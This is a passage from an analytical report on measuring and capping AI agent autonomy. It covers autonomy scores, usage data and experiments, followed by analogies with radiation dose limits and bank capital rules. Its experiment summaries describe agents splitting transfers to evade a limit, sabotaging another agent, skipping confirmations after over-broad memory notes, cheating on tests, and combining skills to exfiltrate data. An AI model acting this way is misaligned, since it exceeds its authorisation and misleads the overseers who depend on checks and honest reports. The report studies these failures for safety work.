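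Autonomy Score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The organisation can choose any weights that aren't negative and add up to 1. If one agent has an initiative rate of 0.9 and a consultation rate of 0.6, and another has rates of 0.5 and 0.3, they score 0.65 and 0.60 with equal weights. If w₁ is 0.3, they score 0.55 and 0.64, so the order reverses. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that heavily regulated businesses may want to give consultation more weight. Two departments could both follow that advice, choose different weights, and disagree about which agent exceeds the cap.

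The score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. Suppose a manager gives the assistant ten tasks, and the assistant creates ten subtasks and consults the manager on ten of the twenty. The initiative and consultation rates are both 0.5, and the score is 0.5 whatever the weights. If the assistant splits the same work into fifty subtasks and still consults ten times, the initiative rate becomes 50/60 and the consultation rate 10/60. The score rises to 0.83, though the manager has answered the same ten questions about the same work. An agent could also lower its score by keeping a long job as one task.

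Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer each try to keep stock without overspending. They gave the agents instructions modelled on the five user roles, from "the user drives all decisions" to "the user only watches". Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but the average was 0.83 and few runs scored low, so telling an agent to defer to its user lowered its measured autonomy less reliably than one might expect. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect for the other two.

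A simple program played the user and approved every request. This kept the consultations from influencing the results, but it also meant that agents earned lower scores for consulting someone who never refused anything. In an office, the same formula would give an agent full credit for consulting a manager who clicks through every prompt.

### How long an agent runs before it stops

The largest published measurements of agents in use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session, but nearly all of the work is programming. Through its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models, Anthropic sees many kinds of agent but only one tool call at a time.

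Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, an increase that tracking only the median would have missed.

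The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that users were gradually learning to trust the agent with larger jobs. Product improvements may also have contributed. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

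Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy because it combines several effects, some of them opposing. A more capable model can finish the same job sooner, as can an agent that hands parts of the work to several *subagents* at once. Both shorten turns without reducing what the agent does unsupervised. People may also attempt harder tasks, which lengthens turns, and new users keep arriving who give the agent less freedom than experienced users do.

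Differences in model speed alone would keep a cap on minutes from holding the amount of unsupervised work constant. Anthropic sells a faster mode of one of its models that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. Under a limit of 30 minutes per turn, an agent in that mode could write as much as one at normal speed would in 75 minutes. The limit could still be useful for making someone check in every half hour.

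A turn's length also doesn't show what a model can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, whereas Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

Counting actions instead of minutes removes the effect of speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A user's prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. In a separate classification, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

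These figures vary with the person giving the instructions. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to twelve actions and 3,200 words. The gap persisted within each kind of work, presumably because experts can describe a job well enough for the agent to continue without further instructions. A cap on actions per prompt would therefore restrict experts first, although they are best able to judge the results.

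Both sets of Claude Code figures cover interactive sessions, in which a user is at least nominally present. According to the later study, the non-interactive use it leaves out is a substantial share of activity. Background execution is non-interactive, so these data are least informative about the grant that removes the person altogether.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

At the time of the February study, Claude Code users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Measured only by approval prompts, experienced users supervise less.

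Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both this and the rise in automatic approval to a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a step. Experienced users let it run, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. They may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

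The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. A count of confirmation prompts would therefore miss most of these pauses, although each one returns a decision to the user. Anthropic says the agent may not be pausing at the right moments.

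A higher interruption rate is hard to convert into a score on any scale, because it can come from attentive users or from an agent that makes more mistakes. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions probably fell because people had less to correct.

### A million tool calls

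Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one from its context. By this classification, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% had a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the office assistant's email grant allows.

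These percentages are reassuring about the average call, but 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. The shares for human involvement are also upper limits. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. However, the shares may miss some human review, because a customer may check an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

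People were involved less often in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps, and experienced users may account for most of the complex tasks.

Claude also rated every call from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings:

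| Kind of work | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

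Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups are security tests, not real attacks. Even so, the table is a good reason to keep the two ratings separate. If a company added them, sending meeting reminders would total 9.3 and moving sodium 7.7, so a cap of 8 would block the reminders but allow the agent to move sodium.

Claude rated the actions using its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each point on the scale, so Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. Privacy limits prevented Anthropic from reading the underlying data. The sample also over-represents agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

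The most serious gap for a cap is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into a session. If an agent reads a contract at nine and leaks it in an email at ten, each call can look harmless on its own, so even perfect ratings of single calls would miss the leak.

### One tool in place of thousands

These counts all depend on how the harness divides the agent's work into tools and calls. A company that wants an agent to manage its cloud account can offer each operation as a separate tool, or it can offer one tool that runs code the agent writes to carry out the operations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses the second design in what it calls Code Mode. Anthropic has described a similar approach for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

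Both companies have a reason to do this even without a cap, because a model has to read the description of every tool it can use, and descriptions of thousands of tools leave little room for anything else. But the change also lowers nearly every count. The number of tools falls from thousands to one. A single confirmation prompt can approve a script that performs hundreds of operations. The agent makes fewer calls, each action the harness logs contains more, and turns get shorter because the model no longer has to respond between operations. By most of these measures the agent appears more limited, although it can still do everything it could before.

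Weighted sums of tools have the same problem, because a tool that runs code gets only one weight. Raising that weight helps only if someone knows what the code can reach, and a script with an administrator's password can reach more than one in a sealed container.

Counting what an agent's account may do is more reliable than counting its tools, because wrapping the tools in code doesn't change the count. A cloud platform checks whether an account may delete a database in the same way whether the request comes from a named tool or a script. The attack surface metric, which uses privileges and access rights, and Microsoft's measure of how many resources an account can reach both work at this level. Neither solves the weighting problem, and both cover only systems that check permissions. Code with an open internet connection can also act on other people's systems, for which the company has no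 permissions on record to count.

### When fewer prompts mean less risk

A cap on autonomy might set a minimum number of confirmation prompts, or charge a team for each one it removes. Whether that makes sense depends on what replaces the prompt. If an assistant asks permission for every script it runs, the company could remove the prompt and either let the scripts run freely or put them in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to the mail archive. The count falls by the same amount either way, but a harmful script can do very little in the sandbox, and the company may well be safer than when a manager was approving code they couldn't read.

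More prompts can also make people less careful about the important ones. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers who had already seen more prompts were less likely to refuse it. If an agent asks its manager sixty times a day for permission to read the calendar, the manager may get used to approving requests and approve the sixty-first, which is to email a contract. Removing the calendar prompts could improve the manager's check of the contract request. A rule that counted every removed prompt equally against the cap would discourage this change.

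In its February study, Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, and says that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because it sells an agent that is more pleasant to use with fewer interruptions. Its data on interruptions fit the argument, but they come from programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. The office assistant's manager has no comparable test for an email that has already gone out.

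### Grants that nobody recorded

All of this assumes that the company's records match what the agent can do. But settings show only what somebody meant to allow, and logs show only what the agent did, which may be a small part of what it could have done. If an agent has never sent an email, for example, its log won't show whether it could. Manadhata and colleagues found channels and stored data by watching their servers run, and warn that this may miss some, so their figures can be too low.

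The gap could do real damage in a security test. Suppose a company tests how well an agent can break into computers in a supposedly closed environment. The agent's instructions describe everything it can reach as simulated, but a misconfiguration has connected the environment to the internet. The agent could then break into a real organisation's systems, and it would have no reason to stop if it believed its instructions.

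Internet access is a large grant, and here nobody approved it, so a cap that added up the approved permissions would count it as zero. A more cautious agent might notice that its surroundings were real, but the testers could not detect the open connection from a total based on the intended settings, whatever weights they chose. They could find it by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before starting the agent. An organisation that caps its agents' permissions also needs checks like this, repeated whenever the configuration changes.

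## Controlled experiments on what each grant adds

Experiments can measure how much more often the office assistant does something it shouldn't once it has an email tool. Settings and logs can show that it has the tool, but not this increase. Researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a change and compare how often it oversteps. If a grant raised that rate by the same amount whatever else the agent had, the increase could serve as the grant's weight under a cap. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and in most of them the increase depended heavily on the rest of the configuration and on the model.

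### Measuring an interaction

Changing one thing at a time can't show whether two effects add. A *factorial design* tests every combination, so testing two changes, each absent or present, requires four versions of the agent. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) crossed three factors this way in 1,200 runs with five models.

Their agents did legitimate jobs with set limits in simulated workplaces. For instance, an agent that sorted a mailbox was not authorised to delete messages. The researchers varied whether the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action, whether it still knew the rules, and whether it was under pressure, such as a release deadline. To remove the rules, the harness replaced the session's history with a summary that recorded progress but left out the prohibitions. Harnesses summarise long sessions because a model can read only so much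 text at once. The agent could always finish the job without breaking a rule, and a violation counted only if the forbidden action changed something outside the agent.

The table pools the runs with and without pressure, which gives 300 runs per cell.

| | No tool for the forbidden action | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still has the rules | 0% | 9.3% |
| Summary left out the rules | 0% | 55.0% |

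Starting from the top left, adding the tool raises the rate by 9.3 points, and removing the rules does not change it. If the effects were additive, an agent with both changes would overstep in 9.3% of runs. The actual rate is 55%, so the interaction is 45.7 points.

Averages can hide this interaction. Ying and colleagues also report that the tool raised the rate by 32.2 points on average and the missing rules raised it by 22.8. Each figure is the mean of a factor's effect with the other factor absent and its effect with the other present, which is the same calculation as Shapley's average over the two orders of approval. The two figures sum to 55, so they are correct weights for an agent with both changes. They are too high for an agent with only one, because the missing rules did no harm alone and the tool alone raised the rate by only 9.3 points.

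The zeros are there by design, because an agent without the tool can't commit the violation. The effects would therefore have added up only if removing the rules made no difference to an agent with the tool. Many real grants, such as the assistant's email tool, work the same way.

In ten further jobs, with pressure and the tool present throughout, agents without the rules overstepped in 62% of 250 runs, and agents that kept the rules never did. For four of those jobs, the researchers also tried a summary that preserved the rules, which produced no violations, compared with 87% for summaries that dropped them. The danger of the tool thus depended on how the harness wrote its summaries, which few companies would think to record as a grant. However, the researchers dropped the rules on purpose, so these are the rates after a bad summary and don't measure how often ordinary harnesses write one.

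### Tools, and how a prompt presents them

The simplest test of a tool is to give a model the same requests with and without it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, did this with bank transfers. The rules set a limit of $1,000 per transaction and banned splitting a larger sum to get round it. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, went through 1,500 runs in all. Without the tool they could only reply in words. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral did so for up to 18% of requests, depending on the type. (The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, which its own results contradict.) With the tool, the models attempted or completed forbidden transfers at these rates:

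| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Request that needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Request that claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

A weight for this one tool could be almost anything from 0 to 85 points, depending on the model, how people phrase their requests, and whether attempted violations count or only completed ones. Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the requests that needed arithmetic when the system blocked such transfers, and completed a violation in 41% when nothing blocked them.

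In one of the paper's examples, a model without the tool declined to send $2,000. With the tool and no block in place, it sent two transfers of $1,000, each within the limit on a single transaction. Splitting payments this way would also get around a budget that ignores small refunds.

An agent can also leave a tool unused until the wording of its instructions changes. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) kept tools and permissions fixed and varied the text around them. Two agents running the same model each had to get a software release through a shared system before a deadline. The platform allowed either agent to cancel the other's jobs, but each agent's written assignment covered only its own release. Kanchi varied whether the reward depended on doing better than the other agent, whether the prompt listed interfering with the other agent's release as an option, and whether it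 stated what interfering would achieve. Each combination had 52 runs per model, and the table gives the number in which an agent interfered with the other's release.

| Reward | The action in the prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Listed, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
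| Relative to the other agent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative to the other agent | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative to the other agent | Listed, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

A permission count gives the same number for every row, because the agents could cancel each other's jobs in all of them. The effects of the wording don't add either. When the prompt lists the action, DeepSeek interferes in 3 of 52 runs with the relative reward alone, in 6 with the stated effect alone, and in 48 with both. The interaction is therefore 39 runs, or 75 percentage points. It is 23 points for GLM-5 and 56 for Sonnet 4.5, though the true figure for Sonnet 4.5 could be higher because it had already reached the maximum.

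The zeros for the unlisted action call for some caution because GLM-5 returned empty replies to about a third of its calls in those conditions. In an earlier test with ten runs per condition, set in a security team's incident queue, it interfered once even though the prompt didn't mention the action. Still, the pattern is a problem for any cap based on permission settings. If someone adds a sentence to the office assistant's instructions saying that a direct email quickly settles supplier disputes, that sentence could matter more than the approval of the email tool months earlier, and no permission record would change.

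### Confirmation prompts and memory

The effect of confirmation prompts is harder to isolate, because products that ask more often also differ in other ways. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 500 harmless requests and counted how often they did something the user hadn't authorised. One request was to tidy a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. One of the four, OpenHands, stops to ask whether to continue, while the other three ran with more permissive settings.

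| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |

Moving from OpenHands to Claude Code adds 26.6 points with Sonnet 4.6 and 8.3 with GLM-4.6. Neither figure can serve as a weight for confirmation prompts alone, because the products also differ in their instructions and tools. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), so its caution doesn't seem to have reduced completion much.

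Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, tested agents that could consult their user but didn't have to in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 short tasks from 44 documented cases in which a real agent had exceeded its instructions. They ran four models at two reasoning-effort settings in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing blocked the forbidden action. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. Higher reasoning effort made no overall difference to the rate.

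Agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, but asking may not have caused it, because agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to notice. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, whereas most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a planted dangerous command. Even if asking caused the whole 7.6-point gap, that would only show the benefit of asking a user who always answers correctly.

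Memory can lead an agent to skip confirmations that the company never agreed to remove. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user objected, saying, for example, "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the same model received the note and a task where a mistake would be serious, such as a large payment, and where inspection would reveal a reason to check with the user first. The system prompt told it to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. Across 200 such scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking less than 1% of the time without memory and 80% of the time with its own note.

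After a user waived confirmation for one small job, Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A judge model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than what the user had said. But reviewing notes for breadth wouldn't solve the problem, because narrow notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones.

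The form of the memory also matters. When Sonnet 4.6 received a transcript of the earlier session instead of its own note, the rate was 33%. The company's records would list both as persistent memory. Notes that never mentioned confirmation were harmful too. After users had only asked for speed on a chore, Sonnet 4.6 later skipped checks in 51% to 72% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks.

For the office assistant, the memory grant and the prompts grant can't be assessed separately. If the manager tells the assistant to stop asking about calendar invitations, an assistant without persistent memory drops the request at the end of the session, but one with persistent memory may take it as permission to send a contract. The experiment compares no memory with memory formed after such a remark, so the 80% reflects the combination of memory and the remark. It shows little about the effect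 of memory when the user never complains about being asked.

### Skills that pass review separately

A *skill* is an add-on for an agent that bundles instructions and often scripts, and users install skills from public registries. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from one registry, ClawHub. A program labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network, and compared the labels with ten forbidden patterns. The combination of reading files and sending data out, for example, matches the pattern for stealing data. On their own, 651 of the skills matched no pattern. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills, 47,075 (22%) matched at least one pattern when their capabilities were combined.

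These structural candidates have the ingredients for an attack but are not attacks. Many aren't real candidates, because the program also assigned a capability when a skill's documentation merely mentioned it. A human reviewer, helped by two AI models, checked 200 matches and judged 18% to be real risks, after weighting for how common each pattern was. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of all the pairs are real risks, assuming that a pair's matches are either all real or all false. The 4% is rough because there was only one reviewer, who saw the models' verdicts first. It still amounts to some 8,600 pairs that reviewers would approve one skill at a time.

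Whether an agent uses such a pair has to be measured separately. Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of skills that together could download a program and run it, and asked them outright to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 runs and issued the command to run the file in 36. Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers then kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, using six models from other companies. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair. The installed pair evidently wasn't why they complied, since they were already willing without it. This control scored written replies instead of tool calls and didn't include Haiku, so it can't establish why Haiku attempted the download in all 39 runs.

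A pair can do more damage when the output of one skill feeds the other. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* and counted a harm only if the simulated system changed. In one group of cases, a read-only skill finds a target, such as a file, and another skill can act on whatever it receives. Harm was close to zero when agents had either skill alone and reached 33.6% when they had both. In another group, a skill only gives advice, for instance that a request appears to be documented. Agents approved risky requests 27.0% of the time with such advice, compared with 15.7% without it. The advisory skill can't change anything itself, so most scores in use would give it little or no weight.

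### The same grant under a different model

Liang and colleagues ran their memory tests on several generations of Claude models. Besides the confirmation scenarios, they used coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. For those tasks, the agents had notes from ten earlier sessions in which they had correctly updated outdated tests. The table shows how many percentage points the notes added to each kind of failure.

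| Model | Acts without asking | Cheats on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +80 | +4 |
| Sonnet 5 | +30 | +16 |
| Opus 4.7 | +53 | +19 |
| Opus 4.8 | +14 | +45 |
| Fable 5 | +4 | +1 |

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, memory became much less dangerous for confirmations and much more dangerous for test results. The risks shifted in the same directions from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. A single weight for memory can't capture both shifts, and neither can a general discount for newer models. Each model in these tests read notes it had written itself. After most upgrades, the new model would inherit its predecessor's notes, and it might behave differently with those.

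Other experiments show differences that are just as large. In Kanchi's incident queue, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered with the other agent in 9 of 10 runs when the prompt listed the action and its effect. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs across both environments. Their explanations mostly cited harm or fairness to the other agent and seldom mentioned that the job wasn't theirs, so they might be less reliable where overstepping looks harmless. In the runs by Ying and colleagues where agents had the forbidden tool but no longer had the rules, pressure raised the rate from 37% to 63% for one OpenAI model and lowered it from 87% to 80% for MiniMax-M2.7, though with 30 runs per condition the second change is only two runs.

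The results from Qu and colleagues rule out a scale that gives each model its own number of points and adds them to the points for the harness. By the independence condition, such a scale must rank the models the same way in every harness, whatever points it assigns. But of the three models in the comparison, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped most often in Claude Code and least often in Codex CLI.

To be cautious, an organisation could use the highest increase that anyone has measured for each grant. It would then count a memory grant to Fable 5 as 80 points, although the grant added 4. It would also have to keep measuring, because providers replace models quickly. In Wang and colleagues' study, the version of Opus tested in April 2026 refused all nine direct requests to download the program. Anthropic then retired that version, and when the researchers repeated the test in May with Opus 4.7, in a more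 isolated set-up, the new model started the download in eight of nine runs.

### Sixteen versions of the office assistant

None of these studies varies all four of the assistant's grants together. Liang and colleagues combined memory with waived confirmations, and Ying and colleagues combined a dangerous tool with lost rules, in settings that included a mailbox and a calendar. None varied background execution. The closest test is 100 scenarios from Liang and colleagues in which the agent has no user to ask and can discover a problem only by running an optional check. With notes from the coding chores in memory, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66% of the coding scenarios, compared with less than 1% without memory. But the user was absent in every scenario, so the figures can't show what the absence added.

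A company could run the missing experiment itself. Testing every combination of four grants would require 16 versions of the assistant. At 50 runs each, that is 800 runs per model, more than three times the 240 that Ying and colleagues used for their eight combinations. The eight versions without the sending tool could not leak anything by email. Comparing the other eight would show whether the effects of memory, missing prompts and an absent manager on email leaks add or multiply. The company would have to repeat the experiment for every new model, and probably after any major change to the harness or its instructions.

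The results would also depend on which tasks the company chose. Qu and colleagues deleted the paragraph of the prompt that spelled out what the user had authorised. On 76 scenarios selected for this test, the share in which Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped rose from zero to 17.1%. On the larger set, where they varied the scenarios at random, the same deletion added 2.6 percentage points. Most of these experiments tempt the agent to overstep, and such temptations may be rare in ordinary work. To get an expected loss, the company would have to multiply each rate by how often the tempting situation comes up, which it would have to estimate from its own logs.

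The uncertainty from small samples matters more for an agent that runs every night. When Kanchi saw no violations in 52 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 5.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that faced the same situation every night would overstep about 20 times a year. Ruling out a rate of one violation a year with the same confidence would take more than a thousand runs of each version without a violation.

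The evidence has other limits. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes or 35 steps, so they could not observe problems that build up as an agent stores notes over weeks. Yu and colleagues tested one kind of task on two models that are now old. Every user in these experiments was a script or another model, so the experiments could not show what happens when people get tired of clicking.

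The experiments also count violations without weighing how serious they are. In the results from Ying and colleagues, moving a meeting without permission and purging a recovery backup each count as one. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action did direct harm, and agents overstepped at similar rates, 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without. A company that used these rates as weights would still need someone to rate how bad each violation is, and those ratings could be disputed in the same way as the impact scores in the risk formulas.

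## Capped totals in other fields: radiation dose, bank capital and privacy loss

Before a company can combine violation rates into one total, it has to decide how many wrongly moved meetings are as bad as one deleted backup. Regulators faced similar decisions about X-rays and radioactive dust, and about mortgages and government bonds. Privacy researchers had to decide how to add up what different kinds of questions reveal about the same person. Each field settled on a single unit and a way to limit the total, and people have since had years to operate right up to those limits.

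### Radiation: one dose for the whole body

Radiation deposits energy in the body, and physicists measure this *absorbed dose* in grays (joules per kilogram). Equal absorbed doses can do very unequal harm. Alpha particles do far more damage per joule than X-rays, and radiation causes more deadly cancers in the lungs than in the skin. *Effective dose* corrects for both with two sets of weights:

Equivalent dose to an organ = Σ (radiation weight × absorbed dose), over the types of radiation

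Effective dose = Σ (tissue weight × equivalent dose), over the organs

The weighted total is in sieverts, or usually millisieverts (mSv). The current weights come from *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), issued by an expert body whose advice most national rules follow. The radiation weight is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and beta particles, and 20 for alpha particles. The tissue weights run from 0.01 for skin to 0.12 for the lungs and a few other organs. They sum to 1, so 5 milligrays of gamma rays spread evenly over the body count as 5 mSv.

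Suppose a worker at a nuclear plant has three exposures in a year:

| Exposure | Absorbed dose (milligrays) | Radiation weight | Tissue weight | Effective dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays, whole body | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Alpha particles from dust in the lungs | 2 | 20 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| Beta particles from iodine in the thyroid | 50 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **11.8** |

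The ICRP recommends that workers receive no more than 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The American limit is 50 mSv a year.

The single unit also helps people plan work, because it lets them compare doses from different sources. A respirator keeps radioactive dust out of the lungs, but it slows the wearer down, so they spend more time near the gamma source. If it prevents 1 mSv from dust and adds 2 mSv from gamma rays, the worker is better off without it.

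### The assumption behind the sum

Adding doses makes sense only if each extra millisievert carries the same risk, whatever dose the worker has already had. The *linear no-threshold model* meets this condition by assuming that the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. The ICRP estimates the harm at roughly 4% per sievert for adult workers, so 11.8 mSv carries a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,000.

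The tissue weights rely on the same model. Each is a rounded estimate of one organ's share of the total harm from an even whole-body dose. Much of the evidence comes from decades of cancer records for survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. The ICRP revises the weights as the evidence changes. In 2007 it raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12 and lowered the weight for the ovaries and testes from 0.20 to 0.08.

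Critics of the model think the body may repair the damage from small doses, leaving no risk below some threshold. If the threshold were 10 mSv a year, each of the worker's three exposures would be harmless alone, but the three together would not be. Although the doses would still add up, the combined risk would be greater than the sum of the separate risks, much as with permissions to read a contract and to send an email.

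Data can't easily settle the question because, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, below a few hundred millirems (a few mSv) it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. The American Institute of Physics reported that a 2025 executive order called the model scientifically unsound and criticized it for making nuclear plants guard against less radiation than occurs naturally. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, defends the model as established and internationally accepted. The order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping it but, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection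 Rules* (2026), narrowing its use.

Even people who accept the model don't use effective dose for everything. According to ICRPaedia, the ICRP's reference site, it is mainly for doses below 100 mSv, though it can be used up to about 1,000 mSv in emergencies. At higher doses radiation also damages tissue directly, and the weights don't account for that. A dose of 2,000 mSv to the whole skin is about enough to redden it but adds only 20 mSv to the effective dose, so regulators set separate limits for the skin and the eyes. Effective dose is also a poor guide to any one person's risk, because the weights describe a reference person averaged over the sexes. A dose to the breast, for example, counts the same for a man and a woman, although nearly all breast cancers occur in women.

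### Working up to the dose limit

A limit alone gives no one a reason to stay well below it. For fifty years American rules have therefore also required exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If a plant can cheaply cut its workers' doses from 15 mSv to 5 mSv, it has to do so, even though both doses are under the limit.

The NRC's July proposal would drop ALARA and leave the dose limits unchanged. Plants would instead take more rigorous measures as workers' doses approached the limits. McDermott (2026) asks whether doses would gradually rise as a result (*regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the NRC was only removing ambiguity, and the agency argues that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. The NRC also proposes a planned extension that would let workers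 exceed certain annual limits if their doses stay within multiyear ones.

Employers can get around a limit on each worker's radiation dose by sharing the work among more people. In the 1970s, American nuclear plants hired temporary workers, known as jumpers, for repairs in highly radioactive areas. A jumper could use up much of a permitted dose in minutes, then hand over to someone else. Every worker stayed within the limit, but the total dose didn't fall. Under the linear model, the expected number of cancers depends on that total, not on how many people share it. An organisation that caps each AI agent separately has the same problem, because a team whose agent has no allowance left can start another agent.

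Measurement can also fail. In 2012 the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that an executive of a subcontractor at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead. Doses recorded this way could still be added correctly, but the total would understate the workers' exposure.

### Banks: a weighted sum of loans

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want a bank with riskier assets to hold more of it. The Basel rules, which an international committee of bank supervisors writes, achieve this with a weighted sum:

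Risk-weighted assets = Σ (risk weight × amount)

Capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The original version of 1988 had a handful of fixed weights. For a small bank with four kinds of asset, the calculation runs as follows:

| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | 100 | 20% | 20 |
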